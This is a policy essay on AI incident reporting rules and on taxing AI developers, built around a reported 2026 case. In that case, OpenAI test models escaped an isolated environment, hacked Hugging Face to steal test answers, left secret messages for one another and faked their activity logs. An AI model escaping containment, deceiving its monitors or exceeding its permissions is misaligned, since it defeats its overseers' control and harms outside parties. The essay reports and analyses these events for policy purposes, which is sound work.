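On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. It was testing both internally.

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. For an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and put the models in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on other online services during the incident.

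Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident". A few days after the news broke, Arnold and Llerena examined the definition of a *critical safety incident* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the event.

The incident does not fit the first category because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, or the second because the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. It does not fit the third, loss of control, because that also requires an injury, although most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its models. The remaining category, deception, has three parts.

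In July it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. They had got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might just have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. More evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a clear case of deceiving whoever monitors the agents, so the deception part of the test now looks much easier to meet.

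*Was this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?* KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to make models deceive their developer or attack a bystander.

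Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to satisfy was that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are both on the statute's list of catastrophic conduct, but stealing test answers is far below the scale of harm that counts as catastrophic under the statute. But the incident was evidence that hundreds of agents could together break into a real company and hide some of their activity. Someone who had doubted that before July should now think a catastrophic attack more likely. The statute gives no method for deciding whether such an increase is "material".

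California's officials disagreed. At a legislative hearing on August 10, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyberattack involving an AI company, which is true but doesn't explain why it didn't cover this one. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack.

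The deadline could also have depended on what counts as discovery. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If that activity was part of a reportable incident, and detecting it counted as discovery, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June, a month before Hugging Face announced the attack.

### The position in Europe and the open inquiries

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. That doesn't settle whether it was required to, since a careful company might notify them even if it thought the law didn't apply.

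It is unclear whether the European duty applies, for two reasons. First, the break-in may not have caused the sort of harm that the AI Act's definition requires, although the code of practice makes this question easier to answer because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Second, the Act may not cover a model that its developer never put on the market. OpenAI said that the prototype was for internal research only and that it had never intended to release it. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exclusion covers such tests.

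There are also decent arguments that OpenAI had to report the incident. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that ends inside another company's servers arguably counts as that, even if the developer didn't plan it. act legal reads the code's incident duties as applying throughout a model's life, including before release. The exclusion is also less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market by then. It would be odd if OpenAI had to report what one model did but not what a more capable one did in the same attack.

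The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

Mission Local reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. He could ask whether OpenAI failed to file a required report. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so he could ask whether OpenAI's framework covered tests like this one and whether the company followed it. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

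For their outside investigation, METR and Redwood agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They studied only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

### Judging the risk before reporting it

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the fourth category is circular. A developer must report an event if it shows deception and increased catastrophic risk, but often nobody can tell whether it does until someone has investigated, and the report is meant to give officials the facts they need to find out. California's form makes this worse by requiring the developer to explain why the incident qualifies. A company that doesn't yet know whether it qualifies must either argue that it does or not report it.

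The company also decides alone whether an event qualifies. If its lawyers decide that it doesn't, no official sees the decision or the facts behind it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

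SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, presumably including a company that has been attacked. But the state doesn't have to review these reports, and a victim may not know whose model attacked it. When Hugging Face made its announcement on July 16, OpenAI had not yet said publicly that its models were involved.

A lower standard of certainty would help. The EU's code refers in places to a "reasonable suspicion" that the model caused the harm, and the FRONTIER Act uses "reasonable belief". Neither entirely removes the circularity, because a developer would still need a reasonable belief about something as vague as materially increased risk. Triggers that an engineer can check in an afternoon would be better, such as "the model reached a network it had no permission to access" or "the model altered its own logs". Officials could then use the reported facts to decide how the event bears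 on catastrophic risk.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Most proposals for reform start by removing the requirement that an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes definitions that require actual harm, which most governments use, from broader ones that include events that could have caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a broad definition that counts near misses as incidents, in line with safety research in other fields.

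The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set up, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A *control near-miss* is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, but a monitor shuts it down before it can leave. Under these definitions the Hugging Face attack was plainly a control incident, whereas for California's officials it was at most a near miss.

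The guidance excludes cases where an attacker manipulates the agent, because somebody did instruct those actions. It does cover mundane mistakes. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, although the State Department processed none of the applications and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Developers could learn little from one such case, but twenty similar cases from different companies might show that agents often switch to the real version when the practice one fails to load, which developers could then test for.

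The FRONTIER Act would make part of this approach binding. The bill text from Representative Trahan's office has four categories that closely resemble California's, but it omits the final clauses of the first and third. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control would therefore count whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of realising what had happened. The penalty for failing to report could reach $1 million a day and, unlike California's, would apply to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones.

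The bill doesn't define "loss of control", a phrase that Arnold and Llerena consider hard to pin down. It's unclear, for example, whether a developer has lost control if an agent ignores an instruction for ten seconds before an engineer stops it. The first category may also be too broad, because an employee who opened a file of weights without the right permission would have gained unauthorised access. The Commerce Department would need to issue guidance on both before companies could comply with any confidence.

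Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also let an agency adjust the list over time, since a kind of event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028. This flexibility could make companies less sure in advance what they have to report.

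They also suggest ways to make wider reporting less burdensome. If a full report would distract engineers still handling the incident, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. For most events that don't need an emergency response, it could report periodically instead, including on how it uses unreleased models internally. California already receives summaries of internal risks, but these cover only the developer's assessments of what could go wrong, so periodic incident reports would add information about actual incidents and near misses.

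California's own plans are less specific so far. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that outside experts had advised on after the summer's incidents. They would expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the announcement doesn't list the events that would become reportable. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, require companies to have verified plans for containing a model, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Since the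 attack, OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger.

Even a much better definition would miss some dangers if it covered only frontier models. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer would be involved in such an attack, so these laws would not require anyone to report it.

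### Objections to wider reporting

California is currently much closer to having too few incident reports than too many, but overload is a real risk for a state emergency agency with other work to do. AI agents do small things that nobody asked for all the time, and an office that receives thousands of reports may overlook the one that matters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. The known cases so far number in the dozens, and the federal guidance already calls for companies to score the severity of incidents. A state could ask for immediate notice of the severe ones and a quarterly table of the rest.

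Security is a more serious concern because a good report on a break-in explains how the model got in, which would also help an attacker. A government office that collects such reports becomes a target. The first notice should therefore leave out those technical details, which should go to the companies that can fix the weakness. Keeping the rest confidential makes sense up to a point. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws go too far by restricting officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, so a finding important to national security could stay with an Illinois agency that has no power to act on it.

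Reporting duties may also discourage companies from testing. OpenAI learned what its models could do because it ran a demanding test, and a company that never tests for hacking will have fewer embarrassing results to report. The duties may discourage candour too. As Hoefer notes, a frank report sets out what failed and what engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests shielding companies from liability when they disclose near misses, or giving them credit with regulators for good faith.

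Shielding developers from liability for incidents they report is reasonable for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. It would be wrong to extend that protection to cases like Hugging Face's, where someone else's experiment harmed an outsider. A law could instead bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case by other means.

The present system of voluntary reporting also discourages disclosure, because the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny and their quieter rivals attract little. A duty that applied to all of them would remove some of the advantage of staying quiet. It would work better alongside a minimum standard for testing, because a company that only has to report what its tests find, and can choose how much to test, can most easily avoid reporting by not testing.

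## Paying taxes and fees on AI development

Starting in January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them. Members of Congress have proposed much larger taxes on the industry. A developer's duties beyond making the payment depend on what the payment is for.

### Four kinds of payment

A *regulatory fee* covers the cost of oversight. If the office that supervises developers costs $10 million a year to run, its fees should bring in about $10 million. A *corrective tax* has a rate equal to the harm an activity does to other people. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. A *revenue tax* pays for public spending or moves money from richer people to poorer ones, and its rate doesn't have to match any particular cost or harm. A *fine* punishes someone for breaking a rule.

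Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments could tax AI to correct harms, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for regulators. One tax can serve several of these purposes, and a tax on data centres' electricity might serve all three.

A fine differs from a tax or fee, even when the amount is the same, because paying it does not make the conduct lawful. Suppose a state taxed every release of a frontier model at $1 million and also fined developers $1 million for releasing one without a transparency report. A developer that pays the tax has complied with the law and may release another model on the same terms, while one that pays the fine has still broken the law and must still publish the report.

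Faivre and Cen note that critics dislike corrective taxes because a profitable company can pay and carry on. The tax is supposed to work that way for a harm that society will tolerate in moderation, such as heavy electricity use. But a tax is a poor way to deal with something nobody should do at all, and Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

### New York's charge for oversight

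Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, large frontier developers must pay a regulatory fee that covers, "in pro rata shares", all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, "fees on developers themselves" will fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office has opened registration, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline.

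"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The office can settle this by regulation, and the department's charge on cryptocurrency firms suggests one way. Under the rules in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, the department divides part of its costs equally among the firms and the rest according to the size of their business. For some of the rest, it sorts firms into small, medium and large by number of transactions and assigns the groups 5%, 15% or 30% of its staff's supervisory hours, according to Cabral, Weed and Castaneda (2023), in *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*.

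The choice of formula makes a large difference to what each developer pays. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and four developers have to pay for it.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Half equal, half by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $2.5 million | $15,000 | $1.26 million |
| $9.4 billion | $2.5 million | $235,000 | $1.37 million |
| $40 billion | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.75 million |
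| $350 billion | $2.5 million | $8.75 million | $5.63 million |

Equal shares would cost the smallest company about 0.4% of its revenue and the largest less than 0.001%. Shares based on revenue would make the largest company pay nearly all of the office's costs, even if it earned most of its money from advertising and needed no more supervision than the others. The mixed formula seems the fairest, since some of the costs are the same for every company and some probably grow with a company's size.

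The department can bill cryptocurrency firms for a narrower set of costs than the RAISE Act allows for AI developers. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, limits the cryptocurrency charge to expenses "solely attributable" to regulating those firms, in proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable". The RAISE Act has no such wording and includes indirect costs, so developers may reasonably ask to see how the office calculated the total.

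A developer that doesn't pay may not operate a frontier model in New York, but the Act's specific remedy for late payment only lets the office collect the amount owed after a hearing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a penalty of $1,000 a day for unpaid fees as well, but the Act imposes that penalty only for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the Act.

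### Taxes on compute and tokens

New York's fee would be trivial compared with the taxes that politicians and researchers have proposed. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists options ranging from local charges on data centres to a federal wealth tax, without recommending any one of them. None of the 34 explicitly taxes training compute, although taxes on computer equipment, cloud computing and electricity would come close. Legislators have gone furthest with electricity. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a leading proponent in Congress of taxing the industry.

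A token tax would apply to the use of models instead of their training. Companies already count the tokens a model reads and writes because they bill customers by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would put an excise tax on tokens. If AI caused mass unemployment, the revenue would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

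*Position* (2026) argues for token taxes over a tax on the compute used to run a model. If a developer halved the number of operations a model needs to write 1,000 tokens, the compute tax on that text would fall by half, while a token tax would stay the same. The text would still replace just as much human work as before.

That is a good argument if the aim is to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay, but not if the aim is to reduce electricity use, because then the government should want a developer that finds a more efficient method to owe less.

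A flat tax on tokens would raise the prices of cheaper models by a larger percentage. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 25% to a price of 40 cents per million, but only 0.4% to a price of $25. Taxing a percentage of the price would avoid this. A token tax collected at the point of sale would also miss a model that a developer uses only in-house, even if that model did the work of thousands of employees.

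Developers might not bear the cost of either tax. Faivre and Cen stress that a company can often recover the tax it pays by raising prices. A corrective tax is partly meant to raise prices, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. But if a senator promises that AI companies will pay for child care, hospitals and small businesses may end up paying a good part of the cost.

### Profits and public shareholdings

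A windfall tax applies to profits above some ordinary return. If a company invested $100 billion and earned $25 billion, and the law set the ordinary return at 10%, then $15 billion would count as windfall and a 50% tax would raise $7.5 billion. Such a tax would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which, Ramzanali points out, make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make large profits, but legislators would have to decide how much of those profits came from AI.

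A tax paid in shares instead of cash can be collected even from companies that have no profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a one-time tax payable in stock, which would go into a public fund. According to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026), the federal government would end up with half of each leading AI company. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, it would need no cash, and an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 5%. Under a milder plan from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, technology companies would contribute to an "AI Horizon Fund" to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.

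Some developers' leaders also favour redistribution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for taxes to spread the gains if AI displaces workers, and in 2025 he suggested a charge of about 3% on companies' revenue from the use of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into it each year in shares, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI has since revived the idea in a policy paper. At 2.5% a year, a fund would take more than two decades to reach the share that Sanders wants at once.

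Owning shares in AI developers would give the government a new conflict of interest. If it owned half of a developer, ordering that company to delay a dangerous model would reduce the value of the government's own fund, and citizens who received dividends might object. A fund without voting rights would have less influence over the company but would lose just as much money from the delay.

The bills in Congress, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Unlike other AI legislation, tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The incoming Democratic majorities could use it, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

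### Setting the rate of a corrective tax

A corrective tax works best when the harm is easy to measure. Faivre and Cen give the example of an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 megawatt-hours, and each one adds $15 to other people's costs. A tax of $15 per megawatt-hour would come to $1.5 million. If the developer can save 20,000 megawatt-hours at $10 each, it will, because spending $200,000 avoids $300,000 in tax. If any further saving would cost $25 per megawatt-hour, it will use the remaining 80,000 and pay $1.2 million in tax. The developer makes the savings that cost less than the harm they prevent, without anyone having to work out in advance which ones those are. It does nothing wrong by using the rest of the electricity.

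The same method does not work for catastrophic risk. The right tax on a training run would equal the probability that the run leads to a catastrophe, multiplied by the damage. For a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the tax would be $1 trillion multiplied by the probability that the run leads to that catastrophe.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe from the run | Expected harm | Tax per 10^25 operations |
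|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $500 million |

The first tax would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the last would be high enough to stop the training run. Well-informed people disagree about the probability by more than this, and no AI catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so past cases can't settle the disagreement.

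A better estimate of the average wouldn't solve the problem either, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on the model's abilities, how securely the developer stores it and who gets to use it, while a compute tax depends only on the number of operations. Two developers with equal training runs would get equal bills even if one had spent $50 million on safeguards. Faivre and Cen cite economic work on this weakness, which arises whenever the state can't adjust a tax for everything that affects the expected harm. Legislators could give credits for good safeguards, but officials would then have to judge the safeguards, and one attraction of a tax was that it avoided such technical judgements.

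Faivre and Cen reply that a government can set the rate low and still raise useful money. That's true, but a tax set that low no longer corrects the harm. If a developer pays $1 million on a run whose expected harm is really $100 million, it has covered only 1% of that harm, and the money would be little use to people who had died. A developer that pays a compute tax therefore still has to take as much care with its model as it would have to without the tax.

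An AI tax could also target job losses. Faivre and Cen describe work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company replacing its staff with AI ignores the sales other companies lose when those workers have less to spend. Other economists doubt that anyone can define an automation tax well enough to administer it. Spreadsheets also replace clerical work, and it isn't obvious why a language model that does the same job should face a special tax.

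### Evasion and avoidance

Tax evasion is breaking the law to escape a tax, usually by hiding or misstating something, while tax avoidance is arranging one's affairs within the law to owe less. Few people defend evasion morally, except under very unjust governments. People disagree more about aggressive avoidance, in which a company follows the words of a tax law in order to escape a payment that legislators clearly meant it to make.

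Under a compute tax, there could be little difference between avoiding tax and evading it. If a tax law copied the European Commission's 30% margin of error and charged $5 million per 10^25 operations, a developer that had used 2 × 10^26 could report anything from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^26 and owe between $70 million and $130 million. A developer is avoiding tax if it picks the lower of two honest estimates, but evading tax if it reports that its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed when it had logged 50%.

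The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic defence of tax avoidance in 1934, when he wrote that nobody has even a patriotic duty to pay more tax than the law demands. Legislators decide what each taxpayer owes, and they can close any gaps they leave. A company that tried to pay its "fair" share would have to invent the number and spend its investors' money on it. But Hand ruled against the taxpayer in that case, who had set up a company for a few days purely to reduce her tax bill, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Following the words of a tax statute therefore isn't always enough, even legally.

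Critics answer that somebody else has to make up the difference. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Employers withhold these taxes from most workers' pay, and those workers have few chances to avoid them. Companies may also have lobbied for the gap in the law that they are using, in which case they can hardly blame legislators for not closing it.

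On its own, this argument would also mean that a worker who retires early wrongs other taxpayers by leaving them more to pay, and nobody thinks that she does. It matters more whether the taxpayer is doing something the law was meant to allow. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, which puts Microsoft's effective federal tax rate at 2.4% and Amazon's at 1.4%, against a standard rate of 21%, and lists both among the top "tax avoiders". But some of the gap comes from rules that let companies deduct the cost of new equipment at once. Congress adopted those rules to encourage investment, so a company that buys chips and takes the deduction is doing what Congress wanted. One can object to the policy, or to the company's lobbying for it, without thinking that the company cheated.

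An artificial scheme is much harder to excuse. Suppose one of the four developers in the New York example stayed under the $500 million line by moving its sales into a company that it controlled in practice but that didn't count as an affiliate. With equal shares, the other three would each pay about $830,000 more. These victims are easy to identify, and they would be paying to oversee a company that was just as large as before.

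### Moving training abroad

Suppose a country taxes training compute at $5 million per 10^25 operations. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would owe $100 million. If training in a country without the tax cost an extra $40 million, moving the run there would save $60 million. Faivre and Cen list such relocation among the main weaknesses of taxing computation. The developer avoids the tax if it moves the run and reports it truthfully, but it evades part of the tax if it claims to have moved the run and does the last third at home.

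A developer that actually moves its data centre to a place without the tax may wrong someone, depending on what the tax was for. If the tax was meant to charge the developer for straining the local grid and water supply, the move ends that strain and the developer owes its old neighbours nothing more. It may owe something to its new neighbours, whose government doesn't charge for the same harm.

If the tax was meant to cover catastrophic risk, moving training overseas achieves much less. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous to people at home when its developer trains it abroad, particularly if the developer then sells it at home. The company avoids the tax without reducing the risk, and may even increase the risk if the foreign data centre has weaker security.

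The most difficult case is a developer that relocates to avoid a tax meant only to raise revenue. Countries routinely compete for investment, and a company has no general duty to stay where it started. The complaint against leaving is stronger if the developer grew with the help of public research, subsidised power and local tax breaks, then left when the first large tax bill arrived. Even so, the government could have required something in return for its subsidies, as many do.

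Legislators can avoid much of this problem by taxing use or sales in the country instead of training there. The RAISE Act already applies to models that operate even partly in New York, wherever they were trained, so a developer can avoid the fee only by leaving the New York market. Bradford Newman, a lawyer interviewed by Cybersecurity Law Report, expects that some companies may leave places with onerous rules. They would lose their customers there, whereas a company can avoid a tax on training by moving only its computers.

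### Why a missing payment differs from a missing report

The state can usually replace money that a developer fails to pay, because any company's money can fund the same inspections. If a developer owes New York $2.5 million and doesn't pay, the office can draw on other funds, bill the remaining companies and collect the debt later.

Often only the developer has the information that an incident report needs. If a model escapes from a test and the only record is in the developer's logs, no other company can file the report. A report that arrives six months late may be useless to someone who could have changed a password the same day. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to report promptly than to pay taxes and fees promptly, even when the payment is large.

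There are exceptions. Officials could have learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and money can be hard to replace when very few companies fund an office. If New York divided the office's costs among companies in proportion to revenue, the largest company in the example would supply 87.5% of the budget. By withholding that money during a dispute, it could leave the office unable to read anyone's reports.

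A compute tax would be based on the figure the developer reported, giving the developer a reason to understate a number that regulators also use to decide which models to examine. If a developer knowingly reported 1.4 × 10^26 operations instead of the 2 × 10^26 it had used, the government could recover the $30 million in unpaid tax years later, with interest, but it would have lost the chance to look more closely at the model before its release.

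## Why governments may require these reports and payments

Reporting laws require developers to spend time and money and give up some secrecy, so a government that passes one should be able to justify it. Supporters usually argue that developers know things outsiders don't, that they impose risks on other people, that each company gains an advantage by staying silent, or that voters have a right to control a technology that could harm them.

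### What only the developer knows

Arnold and Llerena rest their case for incident reporting on the gap between what companies and governments understand about AI. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Governments can't protect people from a serious danger they don't know about.
2. Developers have information about the dangers of their models that officials can't get elsewhere.
3. Developers won't reliably share it unless the law makes them.
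4. Sharing it costs little compared with the harm it could help prevent.
5. So governments may require developers to share it.

Outsiders can learn more about a model once its developer releases it. Thousands of users and researchers can then test it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outside testers are more numerous, more varied and more independent than a company's own staff. Even companies rely on people to notice problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When only the developer's staff use a model, the developer may be the only source of information about it, so the argument for required reporting is strongest for these models.

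Governments may also require these reports because some companies might not share the information voluntarily. Some AI developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents without a legal duty to, but *The California Report* cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored on average only 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. It also notes that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and that oil companies documented climate risks internally, though it doesn't accuse AI companies of the same motives. A law has to work even for the least forthcoming company, which nobody can identify in advance.

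AI companies can lose customers by reporting incidents voluntarily. If one company has reported three incidents and another has had ten but reported none, many customers will prefer the second. When states began passing data-breach laws, some economists trusted the market to encourage disclosure. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes Lenard and Rubin's argument that firms could attract customers by notifying them voluntarily, and would do so if customers valued it enough. This assumes customers can tell which companies disclose their incidents honestly and which keep quiet about them.

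Developers object that reporting is expensive and exposes trade secrets. *The California Report* answers that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that they can publish facts their rivals already know without losing any advantage. It proposes that they give commercially sensitive information to the government in confidence, provided officials can keep it secure. Officials may not be able to, which is a good reason for the office not to collect details it has no plan to use.

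### Risk to people who never agreed to it

Another argument starts from the people a model might hurt:

1. A company that exposes others to a serious risk for its own profit, without their consent, owes them reasonable precautions.
2. Frontier developers expose people to such risks, including many who never use their products or share in their profits.
3. Warning a public authority of dangers, and paying for that authority's work, are reasonable precautions.
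4. So governments may require both.

Nobody can live without imposing some risk on strangers. Drivers don't need permission from the pedestrians they endanger, but they have to pass a test, carry insurance and stop after an accident. Under this argument, AI developers would have similar duties, but individual members of the public would not have a veto over AI.

People who own no shares in OpenAI may still benefit from a medicine that its models help to discover, which makes the risk easier to justify. But this benefit doesn't remove the need for precautions, because the person whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack may not be the person who gets the medicine.

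This argument also supports making developers pay for their own supervision. If New York spends $10 million a year supervising a few companies' risky work, it would be odd to charge unrelated businesses for part of it. The argument doesn't justify a tax on AI that funds child care. Such a tax might be fair, but its supporters need an argument about how to share wealth or replace lost revenue.

Critics who prefer liability would let victims sue instead. If a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to be careful, and it can choose its own precautions without filing reports. Liability works fairly well for ordinary accidents but badly for the disasters that frontier AI laws address, because a developer worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and money can't compensate people who have died. Victims must also find out whose model harmed them before they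 can sue.

Liability and reporting can support each other. *The California Report* suggests that encouraging insurance could push companies towards safety. But insurers would have trouble setting sensible premiums if developers kept incidents secret from them.

### Why each company gains by staying silent

Even a developer that would like everyone to share safety information may have a reason not to go first:

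1. An incident report mostly helps other companies and the public.
2. The company that files it bears the cost in staff time and bad publicity.
3. So each company does better by staying silent, whatever the others do.
4. All the companies would do better if all of them reported than if none did.
5. A law that binds every company can bring this about, so governments may pass one.

Suppose four developers each have one incident a year. Filing a report costs a developer $3 million, and the lessons in it save each of the other three $2 million.

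| | The other three report | The other three stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| This developer reports | It gains $3 million | It loses $3 million |
| This developer stays silent | It gains $6 million | It gains nothing |

In either column, a company is $3 million better off staying silent than reporting, so four companies that consider only their own profits will all stay silent and gain nothing. If a law made all four report, each would gain $3 million.

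People have died because a safety warning stayed inside one airline. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington in December 1974 after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. There's no sign that the airline kept quiet to gain an advantage, so the case mainly shows how valuable one company's warning can be to others.

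The case for requiring reports is weaker if companies can organise sharing themselves. A few developers could agree to exchange reports and cut off any member that withheld them. If each company also gained more from reporting than it lost, they wouldn't even need an agreement. But a private group would share what helps its members, and nothing would oblige it to tell an outside victim or the public. Large firms may also favour a legal duty because it burdens smaller rivals, which is a reason to examine its terms closely.

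### Democratic control

Some supporters of reporting laws care less about correcting a market than about who decides:

1. Elected representatives should be able to control private decisions that could seriously harm the whole public.
2. Decisions about training, using and releasing frontier models are sometimes of this kind.
3. Representatives can't control decisions they know nothing about.
4. So they may require developers to inform them.

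The words "seriously harm" are essential. Affecting many people is not enough to justify demanding a report, since a phone maker affects millions when it redesigns its keyboard. Limited to serious harm, the argument has an advantage over the others, because people can accept it even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that *The California Report* cites, 31% were worried about generative AI and 27% were optimistic. Both groups could reasonably want to know how often AI agents escape from tests.

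Democratic principles also limit what a government may demand. In the United States, forcing a company to speak can violate the First Amendment. *The California Report* notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A rule requiring a company to say whether its model reached an outside network is therefore easier to defend in court than one requiring it to say whether the incident increased catastrophic risk, because experts could disagree about the risk.

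Confidential reports fit this argument less well than the others, since they inform officials but not voters. Voters need some published account, even a delayed one without the technical details. Californian legislators answer only to Californians, although a model trained in San Francisco could hurt people in Ohio or Nigeria. The argument therefore supports federal law and international agreements more than a single state's rules.

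### "Trust but verify"

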